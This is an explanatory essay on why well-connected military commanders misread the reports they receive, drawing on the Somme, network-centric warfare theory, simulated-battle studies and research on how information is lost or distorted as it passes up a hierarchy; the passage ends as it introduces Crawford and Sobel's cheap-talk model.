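# Why well-connected commanders miss what their reports contain

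## How reports reach a commander, and where understanding can fail

Military commanders do not see most of the events they make decisions about. They depend on the displays in their headquarters and on reports from their own units, reconnaissance and neighbouring formations. In a number of well-documented cases, communications worked and the reports described the situation correctly, but the commander continued to believe something else. When a commander misjudges a battle, people tend to look for a communications failure, such as a cut cable or a radio out of range, but that does not explain these cases.

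The available information is everything that the reports and displays within a commander's reach would support if someone read all of them correctly. The comprehension gap is the difference between that information and what the commander believes. It can occur wherever one person, an overseer, must decide based on what others report, such as a duty officer at a power station or the safety lead of a company whose programs monitor its AI agents. Much of the evidence comes from armies because they write their messages down and argue afterwards about who knew what.

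### The route of a report

Armies are organized in levels, or echelons. A company of about a hundred soldiers answers to a battalion, the battalion to a brigade, and the brigade to a division; corps and army headquarters are above the divisions. A patrol's report normally moves up one level at a time. At each level, someone receives the report, decides whether it should go further, and writes a version for the next headquarters up. A person or office that does this is called a relay.

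Commanders of larger units also have a staff, the officers who collect incoming messages, keep the map, draft orders and choose what to show the commander. *The British Army, Information Management and the First World War* lists five forms of written information recognised by British regulations before the war (standing orders, routine orders, operation orders, messages and reports). It also quotes a January 1916 letter in which Cuthbert Headlam, a junior staff officer at Second Army, complained that half a dozen officers had to look at every small matter, until it was "so fingered and thumbed that one ceases to recognize it". The letter is about office routine and does not show that a battle report ever went astray this way, but it gives an idea of how many officers might handle one document in a single headquarters.

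Many modern headquarters also share a common operational picture, a single display of friendly and enemy positions. When one headquarters enters a sighting, a symbol appears on the others' screens, so nobody has to relay the sighting in words, but someone still has to notice the symbol and work out what it means.

Researchers call that last part situation awareness. In the standard account, published in 1995, the American engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Each level depends on the one before it. Endsley treated the decision itself as separate, because someone can understand a situation well and still choose badly, or fail to understand it and choose well by luck.

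### Five places where a fact can be lost

Suppose a brigade's tanks are to cross a river bridge at noon. At dawn, a patrol sees enemy engineers fixing explosive charges under the bridge. The brigade commander should hear of this and either change the route or send troops to seize the bridge early. This process can fail in five places.

1. The patrol never reports it. Its radio has failed, or the corporal takes the engineers for local workmen.
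2. The patrol reports it, and a relay does not pass it on. The company logs the message in full, tells battalion that there is "some activity" on the river, and battalion tells brigade that the river is quiet.
3. The message reaches brigade headquarters and nobody notices it. Two hundred others came in that morning, and the new symbol on the display lies half under an old one.
4. The commander notices it and misreads it. He expects the enemy to retreat over this bridge, so he takes the engineers to be repairing it. Or he accepts that they are laying charges and fails to think ahead to what will be left of the bridge at noon.
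5. The commander understands it and does not act. A change of route needs the division's consent and he would rather not ask, or two staff officers each assume that the other has sent the order.

If the patrol never reports, careful reading at brigade cannot help, and the remedy is a better radio or a better-trained corporal. The puzzle of why well-connected commanders get things wrong concerns the other four cases, where the links work and someone in the organisation has put the fact into words. A comprehension gap can open in three of these cases, when a relay holds the message back, when nobody at headquarters notices it, or when the commander misreads it. A loss at a relay is hard to classify because the full message is still in the company's log, one telephone call away. Whether it counts as available to the commander depends on whether he could realistically have made that call.

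A commander who understands the report but does not act on it has no comprehension gap, because he believes what the information supports. He may have been timid, his staff may have bungled the order, or he may have crossed knowingly because every other crossing was worse. In each case, a later inquiry will find a correct message in the file and tanks at the bottom of the river. To tell whether nobody noticed the message or the commander misread or overruled it, the inquiry needs evidence of what he believed at the time, such as a diary, a recorded conversation or his answer to a question asked that day.

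### The first day of the Somme

On 1 July 1916 the British army attacked the German lines north of the river Somme and suffered more than 57,000 casualties, including over 19,000 dead. Generals far behind the front misjudged the battle for most of the day. Communications broke down at the British front trench, and the battle is a useful case because that point is easy to identify.

The network behind that trench was good. Signallers had buried telephone cable about six feet deep to protect it from shells, and it ran back through brigade, division and corps. A corps commander could speak to his divisions and to his army commander throughout the day. The network barely extended beyond the trench. The infantry carried telephone wire across no man's land, but shellfire cut it. Smoke hid flags and lamps, and runners had to recross the ground under the same machine guns that had stopped the attack.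 Wireless telegraphy might have bridged the distance, but it was not widely available during the war, as Viall (2001) points out in *Maneuver the Net*.

So headquarters received fragmentary reports, some of them false. Observers reported British soldiers inside the fortified village of Thiepval, and for hours British guns spared the village while its German garrison went on firing. This was a broken link, because the available information was itself wrong, and a commander who read every message correctly could easily have made the same mistake.

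Another of the day's errors is harder to trace. Douglas Haig, the British commander-in-chief, wrote in his diary that few men of VIII Corps, at the northern end of the attack, seemed to have left their trenches, but the corps lost about 14,000 men that day. Survivors in its front trenches knew what had happened, and buried cable ran back from there, so part of the failure may have occurred in relaying reports from the trenches rather than in getting them across no man's land.

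In the week before the attack, by contrast, patrols could go out and come back, and the telephones worked. Raiding parties on the VIII Corps front found German barbed wire that the bombardment had not cut. The corps commander, Aylmer Hunter-Weston, was telling everyone that the guns had blown it away, although one of his officers later recalled that the men could see it standing. On 30 June Haig wrote that the wire had never been so well cut. This was a comprehension gap, because the information was already behind British lines, where communications worked, and the senior commanders still believed the wire had been cut.

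### The belief that better links would cure misjudgement

Armies naturally responded to such battles by trying to extend the links, as they had been doing since long before 1916. Viall recounts that field telegraphs and signal flags had connected field headquarters to the wider telegraph network since the American Civil War. During the Second Boer War of 1899–1902, the British army sent more than 13.5 million telegrams. Yet at the battle of Spion Kop in January 1900, the *Times* correspondent Leopold Amery found that nobody had made a determined effort to pass information on or find out what was happening, although the distances were short. In 1915 Brigadier General George Scriven, the US Army's chief signal officer, wrote that the "lines of thought transmission" from the controlling brain to the striking arm should be the most perfect, rapid and certain that science could give.

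Radio, satellites and computers followed, and in the 1990s the idea became a theory with a name. Alberts, Garstka and Stein, in *Network Centric Warfare* (1999), defined the concept as a way of generating combat power by networking sensors, decision makers and shooters, so that they share awareness and act faster. David Alberts and Richard Hayes took it further in *Power to the Edge* (2003), where they argued for moving decisions down to the people nearest the action. The theory rests on four tenets, which Smith (2010), in *Network Centric Warfare, Command, and the Nature of War*, gives as a chain:

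1. A networked force shares information better.
2. Sharing improves the quality of the information and produces shared situational awareness.
3. Shared awareness lets units collaborate, coordinate themselves without waiting for orders ("self-synchronisation") and keep up a fast pace of command.
4. These together raise the effectiveness of the mission dramatically.

Sharing information depends largely on equipment and procedure, and engineers can test whether it has improved. But awareness exists in someone's mind, so expecting sharing to produce it means assuming that people will notice what the network delivers and read it correctly. In the bridge example, those are the points where a delivered message fails.

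The theorists of network-centric warfare distinguished between having information and understanding it. *Network Centric Warfare* (2001), a US Department of Defense report to Congress, separates a physical domain, where events happen, from an information domain, where people create and share information, and a cognitive domain of perception and understanding. Alberts and Hayes wrote in a note that awareness occurs "in people's heads", not in the information systems that support them. They also held that technology is inadequate without changes in organisation, work processes and attitudes. In 1999 Alberts and colleagues had called network-centric warfare more a state of mind than a concrete reality, with only scattered evidence behind it. The belief that a good enough network would cure misjudgement by itself goes beyond what they wrote, but the tenets made it easy to hold because each one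 seems to follow from the last.

Alberts and Hayes proposed "smart pull", in which units post information on the network before anyone processes it and users search for what they need. They argued that the person who needs a piece of information can judge its usefulness far more easily than the person who produced it. This would remove many of the relays between units and commanders, and so prevent some of the loss on the way up. But it works only if users know there is something to look for, and a brigade commander who is sure that a bridge is safe has no reason to search for reports of explosives under it.

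Smith, an Australian army officer, objected that the theory treats command as little more than decision-making and control and leaves out authority and leadership. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine challenged the link between data and knowledge, arguing that information technology can gather more data and move it faster without leaving the commander better informed, because good information in war is rare and often hard to recognise until it is too late to be of much use. The essay also criticised the writers of the 1990s for hardly mentioning the enemy, who also thinks and has good reason to mislead.

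### Van Creveld's contrary argument

The most thorough case against faith in better communications predates network-centric warfare. In *Command in war* (1985), the Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld traced command from antiquity to the American war in Vietnam and found that the telegraph, the radio and the helicopter each brought commanders new limitations as well as new possibilities. Throughout that history, commanders searched for certainty about the enemy, their surroundings and their own forces.

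His explanation is that certainty depends on both how much information the commander has and how much the task requires. New means of communication raise both. An army with telegraphs and radios can control a larger and more scattered force, but needs more information to coordinate it. Its headquarters also ask for more information because they now can. According to Israel Defense's *The Art of Successful Command*, the Prussian chief of staff Helmuth von Moltke ran a war in 1870 with about a million troops and a general staff of no more than 70 officers. Later armies had far better communications and far larger staffs, but their commanders were no more certain than Moltke had been.

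In *Command in War*, van Creveld argues that an army short of information can either build more capacity to collect and process it, which adds channels and enlarges the headquarters, or arrange the task to need less of it, by giving smaller units the means and authority to act on their own. He thought the second approach had generally worked better. The Somme is one of his cases. The British plan ran on a central timetable and needed constant news from the leading troops, so it depended most heavily on messages from across the ground that telephone lines could not cross.

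The US Department of Defense partly accepted this argument. It told Congress that a force's information capabilities matter only relative to its needs, and that armies had historically designed their doctrine to need little information because they could get so little. But it rejected the conclusion, holding that simply minimising one's needs "is not a winning strategy". Both sides compare the information a force can get with the information it needs, but they disagree about whether supply can ever exceed demand.

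Van Creveld's argument is about uncertainty, and a commander can be uncertain without misreading anything. The argument bears on the comprehension gap because of the volume of messages. If every new channel brings more messages to roughly the same number of readers, a correct message is more likely to arrive and go unnoticed. The staff will also summarise more heavily, so a report of explosives under a bridge can reach the commander as a report that the river is quiet. Historical cases can make this plausible, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens or how wide the gap gets, because battle records seldom show both what a commander believed at a given hour and everything his headquarters had received by then.

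## Measuring the gap between available information and understanding

To measure a comprehension gap, researchers need three records of the same moment: what was happening, what could be inferred from the reports and displays, and what the commander believed. A simulated battle can supply all three, because a computer moves the vehicles and logs their positions, the organisers can store every report, and observers can question the commander during the fighting.

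Comparing a commander's belief with the actual situation shows whether he is wrong, but not why, since a patrol might have misreported. Comparing the reports with the actual situation shows how good the reporting was. Only comparing his belief with the reports shows the gap between the information he had and what he understood. Studies often make just one or two of these comparisons, so their percentages measure different things.

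Belief is the hardest of the three to record. Researchers have tested officers after an exercise, paused it to put questions on their screens, asked them to mark enemy units on a map, or inferred their beliefs from what they said and did. A test given hours later also measures forgetting. Surprise questions during an exercise may teach officers what to look out for next time, and an observer who infers beliefs from conversation has to use judgement.

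### Facts planted in separate briefings

In *Information Flow in Battalion Command Groups*, Kaplan (1980) traced individual facts through 13 US Army battalion command groups training on a computer-driven battle simulator. Each group had seven principal members: the commander, the officers responsible for personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics, a fire support officer and an air liaison officer. At the start of the exercise, controllers playing the staff of the brigade above gave scripted briefings to the commander and operations officer together and to each of the other five alone.

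Some facts appeared in only one of these briefings. Only the logistics officer, for example, heard that the speed limit on the open highway was 40 mph. The controllers judged that he ought to pass this on to his commander and the personnel officer, and later to the company commanders. The group then spent three to four hours writing a plan and presented it to the company commanders. After about two more hours of preparation, everyone took a multiple-choice test of 35 questions. Each question offered one right answer, two wrong ones and "unknown", and the instructions were not to guess. Because each fact came from a single briefing, a right answer from anyone who hadn't received that briefing suggested that someone had passed the fact on.

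Members recalled 81% of what the controllers had told them directly. When a colleague had received a fact and still remembered it, members recalled it 63% of the time if they needed it and 37% of the time if they did not. So the groups filtered sensibly, but even after hours of planning together, members still lacked more than a third of the needed facts that their colleagues remembered.

A needed fact had to get through both steps to reach someone who had not been at the briefing. Multiplying the two rates gives about 51% (0.81 × 0.63). Kaplan does not report this figure. He reports 39% (0.81 × 0.48), which covers needed and unneeded facts together.

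The 51% depends on the 81% average holding for the particular facts that other members needed. It also depends on the assumption that an officer who could not recall a fact at the end of the day had never passed it on. That is doubtful, because a logistics officer could easily mention a speed limit in the morning and forget it by the afternoon. If that happened often, more than half of the needed facts arrived. Lucky guesses would have the opposite effect, since some right answers may have come from people who had never heard the fact.

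Members made two types of error: they gave a wrong answer or answered "unknown". An officer who answers "unknown" knows he is missing a fact and can ask somebody, but one who has the wrong highway in mind probably won't ask. Wrong answers made up 35% of the errors on facts that members needed and 23% of the errors on facts they didn't need.

The losses also varied widely between pairs of officers. The fire support officer recalled 80% of what he needed from the intelligence officer, but the intelligence officer recalled only 25% of what he needed from the fire support officer. The personnel officer recalled 17% of what he needed from the logistics officer. These two low figures are based on very little data, because the 25% comes from one fact and the 17% from two, each tested across the 13 groups. The commander's figure for his main source, the intelligence officer, is more reliable because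 he needed 11 facts from him. He recalled 78% of those available. Across all his staff, he recalled 68%.

Kaplan also found that the commanders who passed on the most information generally received the least from their staffs (a correlation of −0.68). He mentions that an occasional commander interrupted and corrected his officers as they spoke, which may have discouraged them from telling him things. This explanation is plausible, but the study included only 13 commanders, and the correlation was one of two significant results among 22, where chance alone would produce about one.

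All of this happened before the simulated battle began. Kaplan tested whether officers remembered briefed facts. A commander could have remembered all 35 and still misjudged what the enemy would do, while an officer who had forgotten the speed limit might have been able to look it up in the written order. So the study is good evidence that facts get lost inside a small, well-connected headquarters, but weaker evidence of how badly its members would have misread a battle.

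### Commanders who were right about 60% of the time

A quarter of a century later, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for experiments that tracked understanding throughout the fighting. The programme, Multicell and Dismounted Command and Control (MDC2), ran from 2004 to 2007. The US Army was then considering a force of fast, lightly armoured vehicles that would survive by finding the enemy with drones and ground sensors and destroying him from a distance. The experiments were meant to find out whether soldiers in such a force could absorb all the information it would rely on in place of heavy armour.

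Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015) describe the MDC2 set-up in *Kinetic and Cyber*. US soldiers sat in mock-up vehicles full of screens and fought a well-trained opposing force, played by military professionals, on a simulated battlefield. Software fused the sensor data into one continuously updated picture. Instruments and observers made the three records needed to measure the gap: the true state of the battle, the awareness that the available information would have allowed, and the awareness that the soldiers showed in their conversations and actions.

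Commanders' assessments of the available information were correct only about 60% of the time. Commanders and their staffs often dismissed or misinterpreted correct information, and they overestimated how complete their picture was. Kott and colleagues attribute much of this to belief persistence, the habit of keeping an assessment despite evidence that should have changed it. Commanders who overestimated the threat slowed their advance to collect information they did not need, while those who underestimated it drove into close contact with an enemy they had not properly located.

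This is the most direct measurement of the comprehension gap in the literature covered here, but it is frustratingly thin. Kott and colleagues give no number of battles or commanders and no margin of error, and do not explain what counted as a correct assessment. The figure also cannot be compared with Kaplan's 51%, which counts remembered facts, because the MDC2 figure scores judgements about a moving battle. Nor does it show that commanders missed 40% of their reports, since a commander might take in nearly every report and still be wrong about where the main threat was.

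In the experiments, more than half of all decisions were to acquire information. Many commanders managed the sensors themselves and delegated other tasks, and the players considered seeing the hardest part of the job and shooting the easiest. Despite this effort, commanders often lost track of which areas their sensors had covered and when. An empty patch on the screen could mean that a wood was empty or that nobody had looked there. Commanders commonly failed to notice these gaps in coverage, which made an ambush more likely.

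A force with thin armour has good reason to look carefully before it moves, so it was not necessarily wasteful that half of the decisions were about looking. But the 60% figure suggests that some of the looking was for facts whose equivalents were already on the screen.

Consulting other people did not reliably help either. In one MDC2 experiment, researchers examined seven episodes in which a decision-maker collaborated with others. Three improved his awareness, two distracted him from something more important, and two strengthened a wrong interpretation, which can happen when people mistake a lack of objection for agreement. Seven episodes are far too few to estimate how often collaboration does harm.

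### A program that read the same reports better

In the MDC2 commanders' defence, their information may have been too ambiguous for anyone to have read it much better. Another DARPA programme, Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID), offers a partial test of this because it gave a computer program and a human staff the same task of estimating where hidden enemy fighters were and what they would do next.

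Kott (2016) describes the comparison in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*. In a typical game, a company of 18 four-man infantry teams and five armoured vehicles fought 20 three-man teams of irregulars in a simulated city district two kilometres across. The company commander started with the positions of perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the enemy and received further sightings during about two hours of play. The opposing players were mostly retired officers who were free to hide, deceive and improvise. In half of the games the commander had four human assistants, and in the other half he had only the program, which received the same information as the assistants. The opposing players did not know which they were facing. Each experiment consisted of 20 to 30 games, and the researchers ran one about every six months between 2004 and 2006.

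To score an estimate, the researchers drew a circle around every position where the staff or the program had placed an enemy. They then widened all the circles together until half of the real enemy positions fell inside. The radius at that point was the error. The program's error was 76 metres or less in 60% of its estimates, while the staff's was 115 metres or less in 60% of theirs. Only 9.6% of the staff's estimates had an error of 50 metres or less, compared with 33.9% of the program's.

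If a program can get closer to the truth than the staff did using the same inputs, then those inputs supported a better estimate. The program does not need to be perfect, because its accuracy sets a minimum for what the inputs contained, and a better program might have found more.

The size of the program's advantage is less certain than its direction. The staff recorded new estimates only about every 15 minutes, while the program logged one for every minute of play. A man on foot can move several hundred metres in 15 minutes, so some of the staff's error may have come from estimates being out of date. The staff and the program also worked in different games, though the researchers had divided the games at random into comparable groups. Kott gives no test of statistical significance. He also warns that the score is based on only the best half of each estimate, and that requiring the circles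 to contain 60% of the enemy could have changed the conclusions significantly.

It is harder to say what should count as "available" information. The program held three-dimensional models of the terrain, down to doors and windows, along with the ranges and capabilities of the weapons on both sides. It could work through many possible hiding places during the battle. Four people with the same reports and a detailed map could in principle have done the same, but hardly in the time they had. Kott and colleagues prefer a different explanation. They saw staff members apply a pattern they had learned earlier and discount the evidence against it, which worked badly against an opponent who kept changing his methods. Slow calculation and a fixed belief would both produce a poor score, so the scores alone cannot separate them. More time or a faster computer would help with slow calculation but might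 do nothing about a fixed belief.

RAID also produced a result that resembles the seven episodes in MDC2. The more often staff members conferred, the less accurate their picture was. Kott and colleagues suggest that conferring used up attention. But confused people also have more reason to confer, and a correlation cannot show which came first.

### Adding reports, screens and emails

Giving people more information might not help if they already fail to use some of what they have. An experiment tested this with 24 civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory, who played a simple computer game. A new target appeared on a gridded map every 15 seconds, and the player sent one of four units to catch it. Text reports gave the target's location. Each report had an even chance of being right, and wrong ones were off by one square. Players received one, five or nine reports per target, depending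 on the round.

The extra reports were useful. If one report gave a target's position as C7 and another gave it as C9, the target had to be at C8. A program that combined the reports perfectly caught targets much faster with five or nine reports than with one. The players got no faster, averaging 19.1 seconds with one report, 21.1 with five and 21.1 with nine. These differences were small enough to be chance (p = 0.62), and the number of reports explained only about 2% of the variation in the players' standardised times. The program is a demanding standard because, unlike the players, it read each report instantly. Even so, the result is a small example of the comprehension gap, since the players had more information, all of it relevant, and decided no faster.

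In a second experiment, 28 pairs of volunteers from a university participant pool split the work, with one person reading the intelligence reports and the other moving the units. In some pairs each person saw only what their own role required, and in others both saw everything. Seeing everything did not significantly change how fast pairs caught targets, but it lowered people's ratings of their own awareness, from 3.32 to 3.04 on a four-point scale, and their trust in their partner, from 3.76 to 3.42. Each effect explained about 8% of the variation in ratings. The ratings may reflect confidence rather than understanding, so they are weak evidence that seeing everything made anyone understand less.

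Telling people which source to believe had a larger effect. One source was 90% accurate and the other 10%. Pairs took 11.2 seconds per target when the display labeled the sources correctly, 13.2 when it gave no labels, and 17.0 when it swapped the two labels. The labeling explained about 14% of the variation. False labels clearly slowed pairs down, but the benefit of correct labels over none was too small to distinguish from chance.

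These experiments varied how much information people received. *Assessing the Impact of Information Channels on the Understanding of Ground Truth* (Worthan, 2012), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, kept the amount fixed and varied the number of sources. The subjects were 12 serving officers who had worked as battle captains, the people who track events in a headquarters' operations centre. Each worked through two 40-minute scenarios. In one, all the information came by radio and on paper notes, roughly as it would have before the 1991 Gulf War. In the other, it came through six sources, including email, chat windows and a digital map. Every ten minutes the officer reported the situation, and at the end he placed units on a map, scoring more points the closer each was to its true position.

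Worthan expected the six-source workstation to make understanding worse. Map accuracy was nearly identical, at 69.3% with two sources and 69.6% with six, a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations. The accuracy of the spoken reports did not differ significantly either, but the test result corresponds to a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, and an experiment with 12 people will miss a true effect of that size more often than not.

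The officers did find the older workstation harder to use. They rated their mental workload at 71% of capacity with two sources and 55% with six, a large effect of about 1.2 standard deviations. Worthan attributes this to radio, which carried about 60% of the information in the two-source condition and only about a quarter in the six-source condition. A radio message is gone once spoken, whereas a chat message stays on the screen for a while. If so, the result reflects the use of radio more than the number of sources. The lower workload with six sources also makes it hard to blame the gap between available information and understanding on the number of screens.

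On both workstations, the officers' reports were most accurate ten minutes into the scenario and significantly less accurate at 30 and 40 minutes. The officers began with a good understanding of the situation from the opening briefing and lost some of it as messages came in. The later situations may also have been harder to describe, because there was more to keep track of.

Real staffs are larger than this, and their members choose whom to inform. Buchler, Fitzhugh and colleagues (2016), in *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, studied a two-week exercise involving a division headquarters and two brigades, one American and one British. They logged every email and paused the exercise twice a day to quiz the staff on, for example, what kind of target the last attack had hit. They then modelled the email links among 89 people to see whether quiz scores correlated with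 the number of colleagues a person wrote to or heard from.

In the first week, people's awareness scores were unrelated to their email patterns. In the second, people with higher scores tended to receive email from more colleagues and send it to fewer. People also increasingly exchanged email with others whose scores were close to their own. Buchler and colleagues take this as a challenge to the theory that sharing information improves awareness, at least for those who share the most.

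Their data allow other explanations, some of which the researchers raise themselves. Writing to many people may use up attention, or people who are lost may write to many colleagues to ask what is going on. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not have the content of the emails. The scoring might also have contributed, because unanswered questions counted as wrong and the busiest senders may have skipped more. Everyone in a unit also received the same questions whatever their job, so a logistics officer could score badly while knowing everything his work required. The study shows that awareness stayed uneven in a well-connected staff and, in the second week, followed the pattern of who wrote to whom, but it does not show that sending email makes people less aware.

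### How far simulated battles can be trusted

The researchers used simulations because real operations and live exercises are difficult to study. Kott looked for real operations to test RAID on and found very few with a reliable record of where the enemy had been. Exercises with live troops are often very realistic, but they are expensive and researchers can rarely control what happens in them.

RAID's commanders sat safely in comfortable conference rooms, and nobody tried to reproduce the physical and psychological strain of combat. Fear and exhaustion would probably make people read reports less well, so the true gap could be wider than the measured one. It could also be narrower, because a scenario that packs a battle into two hours may overload people more than many real days of command would, and a commander who knows that no one can die may take less care. It is hard to say which of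 these effects is larger.

The samples are small throughout. Kaplan had 13 groups and Worthan 12 officers. RAID had more games, but the same few commanders played several each, so its 30 games are not 30 independent tests. The small samples most weaken the detailed findings, such as which staff officer listens to which. The basic finding that people used less information than they had is more reliable, because it appeared with different officers, tasks and scoring methods.

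The published accounts of MDC2 and RAID come from people who took part in the research, which also affects how far the results can be trusted. RAID's researchers had a product to defend. The US Army was already adopting their software, which looked better the worse the human staff did. That is a reason to be cautious about the exact difference between 76 and 115 metres. MDC2's researchers had the opposite incentive. Their programme had built a prototype to turn large amounts of sensor data into good awareness, and a commander who was right only 60% of the time reflected poorly on it. An unflattering result from insiders deserves somewhat more trust, though it would deserve more still if the number of battles behind it were reported.

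### Why an information advantage still won battles

MDC2 found that more information does help commanders. The difference between the information available to the American side and to its opponent was a key predictor of who won. The American players learned from experience to keep the enemy from seeing them. The enemy's sensors were weaker and only became effective at short range, so the Americans preserved their advantage by keeping their distance. Their chances of winning also improved as they detected more high-priority targets.

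This supports the network-centric theorists' claim that information produces combat power, but not the assumption that understanding follows automatically from receiving it. Both findings can hold in the same experiment. If commanders on each side misread much of their information, the side with more of it may still understand more. Some information is also useful without much interpretation. For example, a gunner with a confirmed target can fire at it even if his commander is wrong about the enemy's plan.

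Losing may also explain part of the relationship, because a side that loses vehicles probably loses sensors with them and so sees less. But RAID, using different evidence, suggests the same conclusion as MDC2. Its commanders got better results when their picture of the enemy was more accurate, so understanding the data evidently mattered as well as having it.

An army deciding what to buy would want to know whether it would gain more from adding information or from making better use of the information it already has. Kott and colleagues report that an advantage in available information predicted victory and that commanders misjudged that information about 40% of the time. They do not estimate how many more battles the same commanders would have won by reading it correctly, so their results don't show whether another drone would have helped more than better interpretation of the existing information.

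## What is lost when reports pass up a hierarchy

The commanders in DARPA's experiments saw their sensor data almost directly, whereas a general in an ordinary army sees a version that several headquarters have rewritten. In the bridge example, a report of explosives became a report of a quiet river after only two relays.

Someone relaying a report may shorten it because the next headquarters has no time to read it all (compression), or soften it because bad news could hurt their career or upset the recipient (interest). Even when everyone relays reports honestly, a danger may go unnoticed because recognising it requires combining two facts that the organisation has sent to different offices (structure). Investigators need to know which of these happened, because punishing dishonesty won't prevent losses caused by compression or structure.

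### Compression

James March and Herbert Simon described the basic mechanism in *Organizations* (1958). Someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on the inference instead of the evidence. They called this uncertainty absorption, because the recipient no longer sees the doubts that the evidence would raise. Suppose a patrol saw six men carrying boxes onto the bridge, at 400 metres, in mist. If battalion writes "engineers repairing bridge", the inference reads like an observation to brigade. Brigade cannot check it and can only decide how far to trust battalion. March and Simon pointed out that this gives power to whoever summarises the evidence, because everyone above him treats his conclusions as facts.

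In *Inside Bureaucracy*, the economist Anthony Downs (1967) imagined a hierarchy of seven levels, so that a report from the bottom passes through six relays. If each relay drops half of what it receives, (1/2)^6 = 1/64 of the original, or about 1.6%, reaches the top. In general, if each relay keeps a share r, then r^n survives n relays. Even if each of the six relays keeps 90%, only 53% reaches the top.

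Oliver Williamson, another economist, applied the same formula in 1967 to orders going down as well as reports going up. He argued that the accumulated loss limits how large a firm can usefully grow. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives an example in which 90% of a director's instructions reach a manager intact and 95% of those reach the worker, so the worker receives 85.5% of them.

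Williamson took his evidence from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people retell a passage or redraw a picture, each working from the previous person's version. After eighteen redrawings, a sketch of an owl had become a recognisable cat. Bartlett's subjects often believed they had passed on everything important. Laing (1980), in *Communication and its constraints on the structure of organisations*, sent spoken information through a series of people and found that distortions could frequently produce the exact opposite of the intended effect. A reversed message is worse than the loss in Downs's formula because it gives a commander no hint of a problem, whereas one who receives only 1.6% of the reports may suspect that he is missing something.

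Economists have disagreed about how fast the loss grows as the chain gets longer. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Gordon Tullock called the problem "whispering down the lane" and argued that error increases exponentially with the number of people in the chain. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that it grows only in proportion to the chain's length. On Downs's assumptions, the share of information that survives shrinks exponentially and the total loss levels off as less remains to lose, so neither view is quite right. For a short chain of careful relays, proportional growth is close enough. Three relays that each lose 5% lose 14.3% in total, compared with 15% by simple addition.

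Downs chose the figure of one half as an illustration and had not measured it. His formula also gives every item equal value. The officers in Kaplan's study remembered the facts they needed far more often than the ones they didn't, so if a relay drops half of its messages, they may be mostly ones that aren't needed.

Information theory offers a firmer result, the data-processing inequality. Let X be the situation at the bridge, Y the company's report and Z the version that battalion writes. If battalion works only from the company's report (X→Y→Z), then

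I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Here I(X;Y) is the mutual information, the average amount by which reading Y reduces a reader's uncertainty about X. The battalion staff's version cannot contain more information about the bridge than the report they worked from, however clever the staff are. It contains just as much, and the two sides are equal, when it keeps everything in the report that bears on X. Battalion could cut two pages to one sentence about charges under the bridge, with a note of how clearly the patrol saw them, and lose almost nothing that brigade needs.

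The inequality holds only if battalion has no source besides the company's report. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject Marris and Mueller's suggestion that good monitoring can hold errors down, arguing that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. That is true for a clerk who has only one message. A battalion with a second patrol or an aerial photograph can correct the company's report and may then send up a better one, so each extra headquarters can add information as well as lose it.

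### Interest

A commander ends up short of facts when the people relaying reports drop items at random, but he is misled in a consistent direction when they have something to gain. Downs argued in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964) that officials inevitably distort what they pass upwards, and that the distortions often accumulate from level to level. The people at the top may then get an overly optimistic picture that reflects their own preconceptions. Tullock, a former American diplomat, explained much of the motive in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), arguing that officials rise by pleasing the superiors who promote them.

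Small exaggerations at each level of a hierarchy can add up to a large error. If a company is at 60% of its strength and each of four levels raises the figure by five points, the general hears 80%.

In a study published in 1962, William Read examined whether ambition affects upward communication, using 52 pairs of managers and their superiors in American industry. Both members of each pair judged which problems gave the subordinate the most difficulty, and Read treated disagreement as a sign of poor upward communication. The managers who most wanted promotion agreed least with their superiors, particularly if they did not trust them. But a superior who hears about every problem and misjudges which are serious will also disagree with his subordinate, so some of the disagreement may have come from misunderstanding rather than concealment.

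Later research has supported Read's finding on trust better than his finding on ambition. According to *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment*, several studies confirmed that people report more openly and accurately to a superior they trust. But in 1978 O'Reilly found only weak statistical support for a link between ambition and deliberate distortion, and concluded that ambition explained little. A 1977 study of four organisations had reached the same conclusion. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2012) still names both factors but calls the evidence inconsistent. *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations*, a dissertation on senior civilian employees of the US Army, tested four personal characteristics, including tolerance of ambiguity, and found no conclusive link between any of them and the tendency to distort bad news. Looking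 for the type of person who hides things may therefore be a mistake.

People also withhold bad news when they have no career at stake. In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser gave volunteers good or bad news to pass on to someone else, and the volunteers were more willing to pass on the good news. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, the experiment was meant to rule out other reasons for silence, such as an existing relationship with the recipient, responsibility for the message, or an obvious reward or punishment for delivering it. Rosen and Tesser named the result the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages.

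An earlier experiment on passing on bad news did not show whether people hold back to protect themselves or the recipient. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports a later experiment with 309 participants, who were again most reluctant to pass on bad news. They were about as reluctant face to face as by text message or email. This pattern fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a wish to look good. A staff officer who admires his general might therefore hold back as much as one who fears him. But both experiments took place outside a chain of command, and the volunteers had no duty to report, as a soldier does.

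The field study *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) points to another motive. It examined 9,765 suggestions that employees of a European consumer goods company submitted between 2006 and 2008. Middle managers decided which ideas to send to their superiors for use across the business. Managers in more hierarchical business units sent fewer, although economic theory predicted that they would send more because the additional superiors would catch their mistakes. The hierarchy made no visible difference when the same managers decided with colleagues of their own rank whether an idea was useful locally.

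The company had only three main business units, so another difference between them could have produced the pattern, although Reitzig and Maciejovsky controlled for size. They also ran a laboratory experiment to find the reason. Participants became much less willing to pass ideas up when they believed doing so gave them little control over the outcome, while fear of criticism had a minor effect. If the same is true of warnings, some officers stop reporting because they expect their reports to change nothing.

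### How much a biased subordinate can say

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information can pass between two people whose aims differ slightly, when the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot check it. Economists call such communication cheap talk.

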